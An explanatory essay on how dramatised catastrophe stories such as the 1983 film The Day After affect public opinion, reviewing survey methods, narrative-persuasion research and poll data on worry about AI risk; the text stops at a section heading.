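# How dramatised depictions of catastrophe shape public attitudes to AI risk

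## What counts as a change in attitude, and how is it measured?

Dramatised depictions of catastrophe are films, series, novels and written scenarios that show a disaster happening to particular people, whether or not the work claims to be realistic. Social scientists have studied their effect on audiences since at least 1970, mostly with films about nuclear war. Interest has since spread to stories about artificial intelligence, because both campaigners who want AI slowed down and critics who find such stories misleading assume that the stories change public opinion.

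Writers disagree widely about how much these works matter, partly because they look for different kinds of change. Craig (2023), in *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War*, credits *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear attack, with helping to turn President Reagan towards disarmament. Lowry, in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, writes that it "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". But Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, polled Americans by telephone around the broadcast and found their views of nuclear war and defence largely unchanged. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than a dozen studies of the film in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) and reached a similar conclusion about policy opinions. A film could influence a president's policy without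 changing the average citizen's opinion, and it could make a citizen more worried without changing her mind about what the government should do.

AI risk means the possibility that AI causes severe, large-scale harm, up to human extinction, because people misuse it or lose control of it. Survey questions cover different parts of this. The physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of an institute that warns of extinction from AI, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a much looser question, on a scale from 1 to 7, about whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society. Someone who fears for her job but thinks extinction absurd could answer 7 to the second question and "under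 5%" to the first.

### What a story might change

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds. AI is highly salient to someone who names it unprompted when a pollster asks for the country's biggest problem, whatever their opinion of it. Knowledge is what a person can correctly answer about an issue, such as what developers test an AI model for before releasing it. Researchers often settle for asking people to rate how much they have read, though Kestin and Soares concede that these ratings may not match what people know.

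Risk perception is a judgement of how likely and severe a harm is. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Worry is a feeling that may accompany that judgement. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival.

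Anger, unlike fear of an uncertain threat, involves blaming someone for a wrong and tends to make people want to confront them. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that the share of teenagers and people in their twenties who said AI made them angry rose from 22% to 31% in a year. Distrust is the belief that a person or organisation will not act competently or in one's interest, and people can hold it calmly. For example, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans worry about AI's impact on jobs and have little confidence in either party to manage it.

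A policy preference is what a person wants governments or companies to do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Action is what people do about their preferences. For example, Fortune pictured a small group outside New York's City Hall holding signs for restrictions on AI before a council hearing.

These outcomes often diverge, and nuclear war is the best-documented case. Residents of Pittsburgh in the early 1980s put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, and most Americans did not expect to survive one. Yet according to Fiske, the typical adult seldom worried about it. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but most people did nothing to bring one about. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought war fairly likely but reported little worry. A study that measured only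 worry or only policy preferences would have missed most of this.

Fiske pointed out that support for the freeze was already so strong that a film could hardly add to it. The same may be true of some AI policies, since 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll already backed independent safety standards for AI companies.

### Four research designs

The cheapest design is the correlational survey, which asks people once what they have watched and what they think. If a survey finds that people who have seen many films about hostile machines worry more about AI, the films may have caused the worry, the worry may have drawn them to the films, or a job in software may explain both. Researchers call this problem self-selection, meaning that people who choose to see a film already differ from those who do not.

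Poor measurement can also hide a real effect. In *Messages Received* (1993), the political scientist Larry Bartels used interviews with 758 Americans at three points in the 1980 presidential campaign. He estimated that about a quarter of the variation in their answers about news viewing and newspaper reading was random error. Ordinary regression, which ignores such error, understated the effects of the news by as much as half in some cases. For AI films, it is also hard to find a comparison group. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator*, and people who have seen none of them are probably unusual in other ways.

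A panel survey questions the same people before and after, so existing differences between people aren't mistaken for changes in attitude. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026, at which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. The event was an hour of argument and questions, not a dramatised depiction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average rose by 12 points among those who had read little about the subject and fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts, only two of whom changed their answers. Nobody who skipped the talk was surveyed, so it is unknown how answers would have changed without it. The audience was also atypical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared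 with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

Being questioned twice may also change people's answers. Someone who has never thought about human extinction might guess the first time, think about the question afterwards, and give a different answer the second time for reasons unrelated to any film. The size of this effect is unclear. *Panel conditioning in difficult attitudinal questions* compared experienced survey respondents with novices and found that novices said "don't know" more often, but found no systematic difference in the preferences people expressed. I find that reassuring about long-running panels.

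It is less informative about a survey that repeats its questions within the hour, because people remember their first answers and can guess how the speaker hopes their views will change.

Researchers can remove some of these influences by subtracting the change in attitude among people who did not see the film from the change among those who did. Repeated questioning and unrelated news affect both groups, so their effects roughly cancel out. The effect of the film's publicity cancels out too, which is a drawback because publicity is part of how a film influences people. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found many of the changes across the whole sample, including people who had not watched, and suggested that the controversy around the film had contributed.

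Researchers in a randomised experiment use chance to decide who gets the story, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck. They must also choose carefully what the other groups get. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of American attitudes to science funding, 1,007 participants received one of three things: a personalised AI-generated scenario about a medical appointment delayed by funding cuts, a written story about a girl whom a new therapy cured of cancer, or an interactive placebo. The study included the placebo because using an interactive program might change people's answers whatever its content.

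Random assignment helps only if the analysis compares the assigned groups. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigned 815 people to one of five reading packets, including one labelled "Doomsday" that contained articles on catastrophic risks from AI. After reading it, the 97 people in that group had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers changed little, and the evidence on loss of human control was inconclusive. But Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers with their own earlier answers, not with those of the other groups, so the result has the weaknesses of a before-and-after survey. The safety-testing questions also differed between the two rounds, which could by itself produce a shift.

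Bartels identified external validity, or how far a result holds outside the laboratory, as a weakness of experiments. Participants often see something they would not have chosen and answer questions minutes later, without the reviews, arguments and jokes that surround a real release.

### A film that one adult in ten sees

An invented example shows why these choices matter. Suppose 40% of adults are worried about AI. Then 10% of adults see a film that raises the share of its viewers who are worried by 8 points, from 40% to 48%. If everyone else stays at 40%, the national figure becomes 0.10 × 48 + 0.90 × 40 = 40.8%. The rise of 0.8 points is the film's reach multiplied by its effect on viewers.

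An ordinary poll of 1,000 people cannot detect that. Its margin of error, the range within which 95% of such samples fall, is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) ≈ 0.030, or 3 points either way.

Comparing a poll taken before the release with one taken after it is less precise than using a single poll, because both contain error, so the margin on the difference is about 4.3 points. A shift of 0.8 points would be two million people in a country of 250 million adults, but shrinking the margin to that size would take nearly 29,000 people in each poll. Opinion also moves for other reasons, as the nine-point rise in anger among young Americans shows. A flat national poll is therefore good evidence that a film did not transform opinion, but very weak evidence that it had no effect.

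Even comparing viewers with non-viewers would not reliably detect the 8-point effect in this poll. Only about 100 of the 1,000 respondents saw the film, so the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 10 points. An experiment that showed the film to a random half of the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about 6 points and would usually detect the effect.

Now suppose that a much larger survey measures the gap precisely. Scaled to 1,000 adults, it finds this:

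| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Saw the film | 48 | 52 | 48% |
| Did not see it | 360 | 540 | 40% |
| All adults | 408 | 592 | 40.8% |

The table is consistent with a film that made eight in every hundred viewers worried, but also with a film that had no effect. If 408 people were worried all along, and 48 of them bought tickets along with 52 of the 592 who were not worried, the table would be the same. Worried people would only have to be slightly more likely to go, with about 11.8% of them attending against 8.8% of the rest. A survey before the release would distinguish the two cases, because 40% of future viewers would already be worried if the film had the effect, and 48% if it had none. Even then, some people may have been growing more worried anyway and bought a ticket for that reason, which only random assignment can rule out.

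Publicity adds a different error. If trailers and arguments in the press raise worry by 3 points among all adults, and seeing the film raises it by another 8 points among the tenth who watch it, the national figure rises by 3.8 points. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would still give an effect of 8 points, or 0.8 nationally, and would miss the 3 points due to publicity.

### Catastrophes nobody has lived through

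Fiction may influence attitudes to AI risk more than attitudes to familiar dangers. Bartels modelled an opinion as an average of a person's existing view and a new message, each weighted by its certainty. In this model, people who have been through a flood have a firm opinion about floods, so a film will shift it little. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so existing opinions should weigh less and a film should shift them further. *Experimental Demonstrations of the “Not-So-Minimal” Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) supports the general idea that media matter where people have no direct experience. In its experiments, television news strongly affected which problems viewers considered important.

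Nuclear war is again a partial parallel. Fiske noted that Americans who had never seen one described it to interviewers mostly in the abstract, as ruin and empty land, whereas Hiroshima survivors spoke almost entirely of human misery. A film can show the particular people missing from the abstract descriptions.

This argument is weakened by the fact that people with no experience of AI can still have opinions about it. By 2016, about four in five Americans in the survey mentioned above had seen at least one well-known AI film. If those films helped to form their first ideas about AI, another film may add little, and a study that begins a fortnight before the new film's release will find a small effect. Bartels made the same criticism of election research, arguing that an eight-month panel cannot capture the media's influence on opinions that people formed before the first interview.

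## How can a made-up story change what people believe?

If films formed people's first ideas about AI, people must take beliefs from stories they know are made up. Experiments suggest that they do, even on trivial matters. In 1991 the psychologists Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice gave students a story about a mock kidnapping in which the characters make false claims in passing, such as that mental illness is contagious or that brushing your teeth is bad for them. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, report that students who had read the false version of a claim took longer afterwards to judge whether it was true. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert's general explanation is that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it.

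Researchers have proposed several routes from a story to a belief, and more than one may be at work in the same viewer.

### Absorption in the story

The best-studied route is narrative transportation, the state of being absorbed in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, argued that absorbed readers focus their attention, mental imagery and feelings on the story's events, and so lose touch with some real-world facts, including ones that contradict the story. They are also enjoying themselves and don't want to stop to dispute it. The events feel a little like first-hand experience, and readers who like a character give more weight to what that character believes.

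Green and Brock tested this with "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Students rated their own absorption on a 15-question scale, and those who were more absorbed thought such stabbings were more common. In another experiment, students circled any passage that seemed false, and the absorbed readers circled fewer. Among 50 students who had given their opinions five to nine weeks earlier, those opinions did not predict absorption, which suggests that students were not absorbed just because the story matched what they already thought.

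Absorbed readers may still differ from others in some unmeasured way, and only the fourth experiment changed how absorbed readers were. Some students read a fable about a starving boy and his dog on an iceberg as they would read for pleasure, while others searched it for words too hard for a ten-year-old. The students searching for words were less absorbed, and scored 4.65 on a seven-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, against 4.86 for the ordinary readers and 4.50 for people who had read a different story or none. Distraction removed more than half of the story's effect, but the whole effect was only about a third of a point. Similar instructions had failed to reduce absorption in the murder story.

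Later evidence gives the theory less support. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled experiments that compared stories with non-narrative messages such as brochures. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Stories absorbed people more, but absorption accounted for only about 0.01 standard deviations of their persuasive advantage, while other factors accounted for 0.13. Few of the experiments had measured absorption, so this split is rough.

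### Vivid pictures and bad feelings

Another explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced it in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, people listened to lists of names, such as one with 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and most wrongly said that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. Similarly, someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe might easily remember a scene from a film and mistake that ease for evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

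Appel and Richter describe a 1994 experiment in which vivid accounts of individual carjackings distorted readers' ideas of what usually happens in a carjacking. The distortion was greater a week later than immediately after reading.

Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. For *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented illness. Compared with students who imagined nothing, those who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, and those who struggled to imagine an inflamed liver thought they were less likely to. A film about robot soldiers might therefore raise the perceived risk of robot soldiers without raising that of a danger that is harder to picture.

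The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge how risky something is by how one feels about it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues (2000) gave people information about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. The dread caused by a frightening film would make the risks of AI seem larger and its benefits smaller.

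A story can make a risk seem greater by making people feel bad, but this effect may be too general to explain opinions about AI in particular. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that reading about one tragic death raised people's estimates of deaths from many causes, and raised them as much for unrelated causes as for similar ones. By that logic, a sad film about leukaemia should make people more worried about AI. The kind of bad feeling also matters. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and angry people judged them optimistically, so a film that leaves its audience angry at a company might not make the danger seem greater.

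### Years of viewing, and fiction as memory

Cultivation is the gradual effect of heavy television viewing on people's beliefs about the world. George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in *Living with Television* (1976) that television repeats the same picture of the world across thousands of programmes, and that heavy viewers come to believe the picture is accurate. They found that heavy viewers estimated their chance of encountering violence as higher than light viewers did.

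The evidence is mostly correlational, because nobody can randomly assign people to decades of television. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed Toronto residents for *Television Viewing and Fear of Victimization* (1979) and found that the overall link between viewing and fear disappeared once they controlled for neighbourhood crime. People in dangerous areas watched more television and had more reason to be afraid. The same doubt applies when a researcher on stories, in The Conversation, attributes the political tolerance of Harry Potter fans to cultivation, since tolerant children may have liked the books more.

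The political scientists Daniel and Musgrave (2017) proposed in *Synthetic experiences* that people use fiction as if it were remembered evidence. A reader becomes absorbed in an invented event and stores it in memory. According to a summary of the idea in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), the memory then mixes with factual knowledge and crowds it out. When something similar really happens, the reader draws on this "synthetic experience" as a precedent. Availability concerns only how likely an event seems, whereas a synthetic experience would also suggest who is probably behind the event and which responses work.

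Experiments support the claim about memory. Many of Green and Brock's participants later forgot whether they had read fact or fiction, and their most common mistake was to remember the fiction as true. Appel and Richter cite a 2003 study in which readers could usually tell, shortly after reading, which facts had come from a story, but were less accurate after a week.

Political influence is harder to establish. Daniel and Musgrave's main case is the thriller writer Tom Clancy, whom American officials and members of Congress cited during the Reagan and Bush years. *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019) includes several responses. David Sylvan objected that people may have read Clancy because they already shared his views, which is self-selection again. Valerie Hudson doubted that anyone could separate one novel's influence from that of all the contradictory stories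 a person knows. She added that a fictional precedent persuades colleagues only if they know the story too. In 2003 the Pentagon had to arrange a screening of *The Battle of Algiers*, a film about an insurgency, because so few officers had heard of it. Daniel and Musgrave themselves expect any single work to have only a slight influence in aggregate.

### How large is the average effect?

Experiments have shown how much stories persuade people more clearly than why. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled dozens of studies and found that exposure to a story correlated with beliefs (0.17), attitudes (0.19) and intentions (0.17) that matched it. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation between people who were exposed to the story and people who weren't.

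*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) draws on a larger collection of studies, including many recent field experiments. Across 63 comparisons, film, television or radio stories had an average effect of 0.236 standard deviations relative to no message or an irrelevant one.

To turn that into percentage points, suppose that worry about AI follows a bell curve and that 40% of adults lie above the line that counts as "worried". That line is 0.253 standard deviations above the average. If a film shifts everyone who sees it by 0.236, the line is only 0.017 above their new average, and 49% of them lie beyond it. The rise of 9 points is close to the 8 points of the invented film in the previous section. The same calculation gives very different answers for different kinds of experiment in Rahmani and colleagues' data:

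| Type of experiment | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval | 40% worried becomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 | 49% |
| Laboratory | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 | 53% |
| Online | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.57 | 51% |
| Field | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 | 44% |

The field experiments come closest to ordinary viewing, and their average is compatible with no effect at all.

Even these figures may overstate how persuasive stories about catastrophe are. Where it was unclear which way a story should move people, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the change but not its direction, which raises the average and hides any backfiring. Most of the experiments concerned health or prejudice. Only four measured how important people thought an issue was, the outcome closest to salience, and the result was too imprecise to be useful. The study closest in subject, *Narrative Versus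 Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), found that stories about the environment raised both risk perception and the intention to act. The effect on risk perception was stronger for video.

Researchers have not settled whether novels persuade as well as films. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a review of 25 studies, found a significant effect for audio and video but none for print. Oschatz and Marker estimated a larger effect for print (0.23) than for audio and video (0.08), though the difference could be due to chance.

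It is also unclear whether stories persuade better than plain information. Xu (2022) compared narrative with statistical evidence in 65 pairs of messages and found practically no difference in persuasiveness. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) examined 30 earlier reviews and found mixed results when stories were compared with statistics, though stories were more persuasive than other kinds of comparison message. A film about AI may therefore change a viewer's mind no more than a good lecture would. But far more people will watch the film, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest that attracting an audience may be the main advantage of stories.

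### Does the effect grow or fade?

Appel and Richter found that a story's effect on readers' beliefs grew over time. They gave 58 people in Cologne a 19-page version of the kidnapping story, containing eight true and eight false claims about the real world, and gave another 23 people an unrelated story. Half of the participants answered questions immediately and half two weeks later. On a nine-point scale, the false claims lowered readers' agreement with the truth by 0.34 points immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Readers' confidence in those answers also seemed to recover over time, but that change could have been due to chance.

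Psychologists call such delayed growth a sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues studied it in the 1980s and attributed it to people forgetting their reason for doubting a message faster than they forget the message. Here the reason for doubt would be that the story is fiction. An example with numbers invented to fit Appel and Richter's result shows how this could work. Suppose the false claims would shift readers' beliefs by 0.85 points if readers took them at face value, but knowing the story is fiction removes 60% of this, leaving an immediate shift of 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34. Two weeks later, readers have forgotten some of the content, so the full shift would be 0.76. But they have also nearly forgotten where they read it and discount it by only 20%, so the shift is now 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.61. Appel and Richter did not test whether their readers had forgotten the source.

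Most other research suggests that a story's effect fades over time. In Rahmani and colleagues' data, the average effect was 0.27 when measured immediately and 0.20 when measured later. The two averages come from different experiments, and the difference could be due to chance. But almost all the experiments that measured both short-term and long-term effects showed a decline.

In *After the Credits Roll*, Albertson and Lawrence (2009) ran two field experiments with factual television. They asked a random part of each sample to watch a programme at home and interviewed everyone over the following weeks. Some people ignored the request, and some who weren't asked watched anyway, so Albertson and Lawrence used the random request to estimate the effect of watching. For example, if 60% of those asked and 10% of the others had watched, a 5-point gap between the groups' opinions would imply an effect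 of 5 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 10 points on those who watched because of the request.

One programme was a three-night series on drug addiction. When interviews began ten days later, viewers were more favourable to spending on treatment and less favourable to prison. The other was a half-hour debate on affirmative action, which had no detectable effect on attitudes even though interviews began the next day. Albertson and Lawrence cite other experiments in which the effects of political messages had vanished within ten days or a month, and they attribute the series' lasting effect to the repetition of its message. But the series also argued for one side throughout, while the debate presented both, so repetition may not be the reason.

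The forgotten-source explanation could reconcile these findings. Viewers have little reason to doubt a documentary, so forgetting the source wouldn't make them believe it more, and in the invented example their shift would fall from 0.85 to 0.76. The type of belief probably matters too. Readers in Cologne were unlikely to hear arguments over the next two weeks about whether exercise weakens the heart, one of the story's false claims, whereas people regularly hear new arguments about drugs or affirmative action. The findings could also differ by chance, since Appel and Richter compared two groups of only 29 readers.

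Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories over other messages was 0.14 immediately after exposure and 0.16 at a later measurement, on average about two months after exposure. This doesn't show that the effects last, because the gap could stay the same while the effects of both stories and other messages shrank. Nearly all the studies they reviewed were about health. For fiction alone, the later advantage was 0.08, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

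If this reading is right, the alarm people feel after a film about AI should fade within weeks, but they may still believe a passing claim in the dialogue about what computers can do.

### Why a story may fail or backfire

Green and Brock found little sign that people dismiss a story because it is fiction. "Murder at the Mall" was about as persuasive when they presented it as a short story, or even as a doctor's dream, as when they presented it as a newspaper report. But the story was realistic and came from a true case. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students, those who found a story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. An implausible plot probably weakens a film's influence more than the label "fiction" does.

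People's existing views also affect how they interpret a story. The American comedy *All in the Family* made fun of a bigot called Archie Bunker. In *Archie Bunker's Bigotry* (1974), Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach reported that prejudiced viewers were more likely than others to identify with Archie and to think that he came out on top. Similarly, a film in which engineers stop a runaway machine at the end could reassure viewers who already trust engineers.

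A story may also convince people of a danger and leave them feeling helpless. The communication researcher Kim Witte described how this might happen in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). People first judge whether a threat is serious and could reach them. If they think it is both, they consider whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who see such a response try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

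In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen pooled the evidence and found that strong fear combined with convincing advice changed behaviour most, while strong fear with weak advice produced the most defensiveness. So fear moves people to act mainly when they see something effective to do. It is less certain that fear can backfire. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, reviewed 127 articles and found that advice made frightening messages more effective, but found no conditions in which fear made people behave worse.

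Much of this research concerns health, where the advice might be to get vaccinated, which one person can do in an afternoon. It is much harder to say what a frightened viewer should do about nuclear weapons or AI, and most of the options, such as pressing for a law, work only if many other people do the same.

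## What did nuclear-war films do to public opinion?

Most evidence about audiences for nuclear-war films comes from a single broadcast. The American network ABC showed *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, and according to Fiske, dozens of research teams tried to measure its effects.

*The Day After* follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman around Kansas City, near American missile silos. For the first hour they go to work and prepare for a wedding while news bulletins report a growing crisis with the Soviet Union. Then American missiles launch, Soviet missiles arrive, and for about three minutes people and animals burn on screen. In the second hour the survivors lose their hair and teeth to radiation sickness, squatters kill the farmer, and the dying doctor returns home to find rubble. A closing caption says that a real attack would probably be worse.

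Crossen and colleagues put the audience at over 80 million. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts it at about 100 million, including more than half of American adults. Forecasts had ranged from 30 to 80 million.

Campaigners and their opponents both expected the film to change minds. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, hoped the film would bring it many recruits. Supporters of deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by being able to retaliate, feared that it would. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Some activists worried instead that viewers would feel too hopeless to act.

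Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), an antinuclear group, kept the day after the broadcast free to help distraught viewers. PSR's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after “The Day After”* (2018) credits the film with "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons". The surveys support that claim for some kinds of opinion and contradict it for others.

### Distress on the night

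The film upset people, but less than the experts had feared and probably not for long. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, gave mood questionnaires to 37 volunteers just before and after they watched it. Average anxiety on a standard 20-item scale rose from 40.9 to 54.7. Scores for depression and hostility rose by more than half. Thirteen volunteers were active in groups that raised awareness of nuclear war, and the film upset them about as much as it upset the others.

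Nineteen people filled in the questionnaires again three days later, and their moods were roughly back to where they had started:

| Average score of the 19 | Before | Just after | 72 hours later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anxiety (20-item scale) | 43.8 | 55.5 | 42.2 |
| Depression | 15.9 | 20.1 | 14.8 |
| Hostility | 9.3 | 13.2 | 10.5 |

This is weak evidence of recovery. Daniel and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in such a small group, and they could not find out why the other 18 had dropped out. People who still felt terrible may have been the least willing to fill in another form. Fiske cites a study by Stuart Oskamp and colleagues that suggests a slower recovery, with the emotional effects lasting at least a couple of weeks.

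Daniel and colleagues also compared their results with an older experiment that used the same anxiety scale. The men in their group became 11 points more anxious while watching the destruction of Kansas City. Male students in the older experiment had become 14 points more anxious while watching a film about accidents in a woodworking shop. Daniel and colleagues suggest that viewers may have protected themselves from the larger catastrophe through denial, or that an injury from a saw seemed more likely to happen to them.

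Before the broadcast, people had worried most about its effect on children. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) reports a random telephone survey, conducted the night after the broadcast, of parents with children aged 3 to 18. Older children were more upset than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this because young children respond mainly to what they see, while older ones also respond to what it means. The parents did not describe the film as very upsetting overall. Parents may not notice everything their children feel, but the telephone helplines were also quiet. A Washington-area operator told reporters that the staff had expected a panic but people had reacted thoughtfully.

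The warnings may have caused some of the distress. Fiske cites a 1984 experiment by D. J. Baumann and colleagues suggesting that expecting to be upset made the film more upsetting, though she notes that Schofield and Pavelchak's data suggested the opposite.

### What people thought about, and what they pictured

The clearest effect was on salience. In several studies, people said they thought about nuclear war more after the broadcast than before. One of them, Cross and Saxe's *The Day After* (1984), surveyed 435 randomly chosen residents of the Boston area. The increase faded within several weeks.

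Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast of *The Day After* for *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985). They found that how much people thought and knew about nuclear war changed more than their attitudes did. Newspaper coverage and conversations about the film had more influence than the film itself.

The film also changed how people pictured the aftermath of a nuclear war. Feldman and Sigelman, like Oskamp and colleagues, found that people became considerably more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies, social order and the chance of rebuilding the country. The film's second hour dealt with these subjects. Young people and those with little political experience were especially likely to say they had learned a lot, as one would expect if weakly held beliefs are the easiest to change.

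National polls give a rough idea of how prominent the issue became. Powell's master's thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), collected 69 surveys from 1982 to 1994 that asked Americans to name the country's main problem. On 8 December 1983, eighteen days after the broadcast, 18% gave an answer related to nuclear war, compared with an average of 9% for the year. But the economy was still far ahead at 52%, and the film was not the only nuclear news. The astronomer Carl Sagan had just written in a Sunday newspaper supplement that smoke from burning cities could darken and freeze the earth, and on 23 November Soviet negotiators had walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

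### A household survey that disagreed with the polls

Schofield and Pavelchak thought that by concentrating on government policy, the polls had given a misleading impression of the film. In their own survey, they also asked about feelings, expectations and intentions, and found substantial changes in most of these. After the broadcast, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, had less wish to survive one, and believed less strongly that their own actions could help prevent one. Schofield and Pavelchak described the reaction as depressive. Yet people were more likely than before to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially those who had watched the film.

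Fiske had come to a different conclusion about two of these outcomes. In a review that included earlier papers by Schofield and Pavelchak, she wrote that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of efficacy or on how likely they thought a war was. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since someone surveyed by telephone an hour after the film has had no time to talk it over. But a survey that takes longer also picks up more of the effects of other news. When non-viewers change as much as viewers do, it is hard to separate the effect of the film's publicity from that of other events, such as the Soviet walkout.

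Self-selection makes the film's effect on viewers' sense of efficacy particularly hard to study. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a thesis that included a study of the film, found no effects of watching it, but did find that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch. If the film then weakened that feeling, a survey taken only afterwards might show viewers and non-viewers at the same level, and the effect would be missed.

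### Opinions about weapons

On the evening of the broadcast, Crossen and colleagues surveyed random national samples by telephone before and after the film. They asked about defence spending, a nuclear freeze, disarmament, the likelihood and severity of nuclear war, and whether people felt able to influence such matters. Views of weapons and nuclear war hardly changed. Other news is unlikely to explain this result, because only a few hours separated the surveys.

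Support for President Reagan did rise. Crossen and colleagues called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the tendency to back a leader when the country seems to be in danger. Another possible cause is the live discussion ABC showed as soon as the film ended, in which Secretary of State George Shultz said that the horror of nuclear war was the reason for American policy. Some respondents to the later survey may have heard him.

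None of the studies in Fiske's review found an effect on policy preferences, although their samples ranged from a single classroom to the whole country and they measured attitudes from minutes to months after viewing. Views on arms control, military spending and the government's handling of war and peace stayed about the same.

*When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) is a partial exception. Steyaert expected the film to weaken viewers' intention to prevent nuclear war, because it frightened them without offering a remedy. Steyaert tested 63 undergraduates before and after they saw the film, and also gave questionnaires to 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers came to feel more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favourable to nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggests that the publicity made non-viewers think about the subject without the film's images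 in mind. That is possible, but most similar studies did not find this pattern, and people can dislike nuclear weapons without wanting a particular policy on them.

A drama with the opposite politics had equally little effect. In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a miniseries about life in the United States after a Soviet takeover. William Adams, who had worked on the telephone surveys with Crossen, polled the same people before and after the series. According to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), the share who thought the country spent too much on its military was 45% beforehand and 42% among those who watched. The share who thought it spent too little stayed at 15%.

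A small effect of *The Day After* could still have escaped the pollsters. By 1982 as many as 80% of Americans supported a freeze. If the film had been as persuasive as the average filmed or broadcast story in Rahmani and colleagues' data, with an effect of 0.236 standard deviations, support among viewers would have risen to about 86%. With 55% of adults watching, national support would then have risen by

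0.55 × 6 ≈ 3 points.

The difference between two polls of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3.5 points at that level of support, so a single pair of polls could easily have missed the change. The many other studies make a change of that size less likely, but a lot of them were small, so they don't rule it out. They do rule out the mass conversion that both sides had predicted.

### What viewers did

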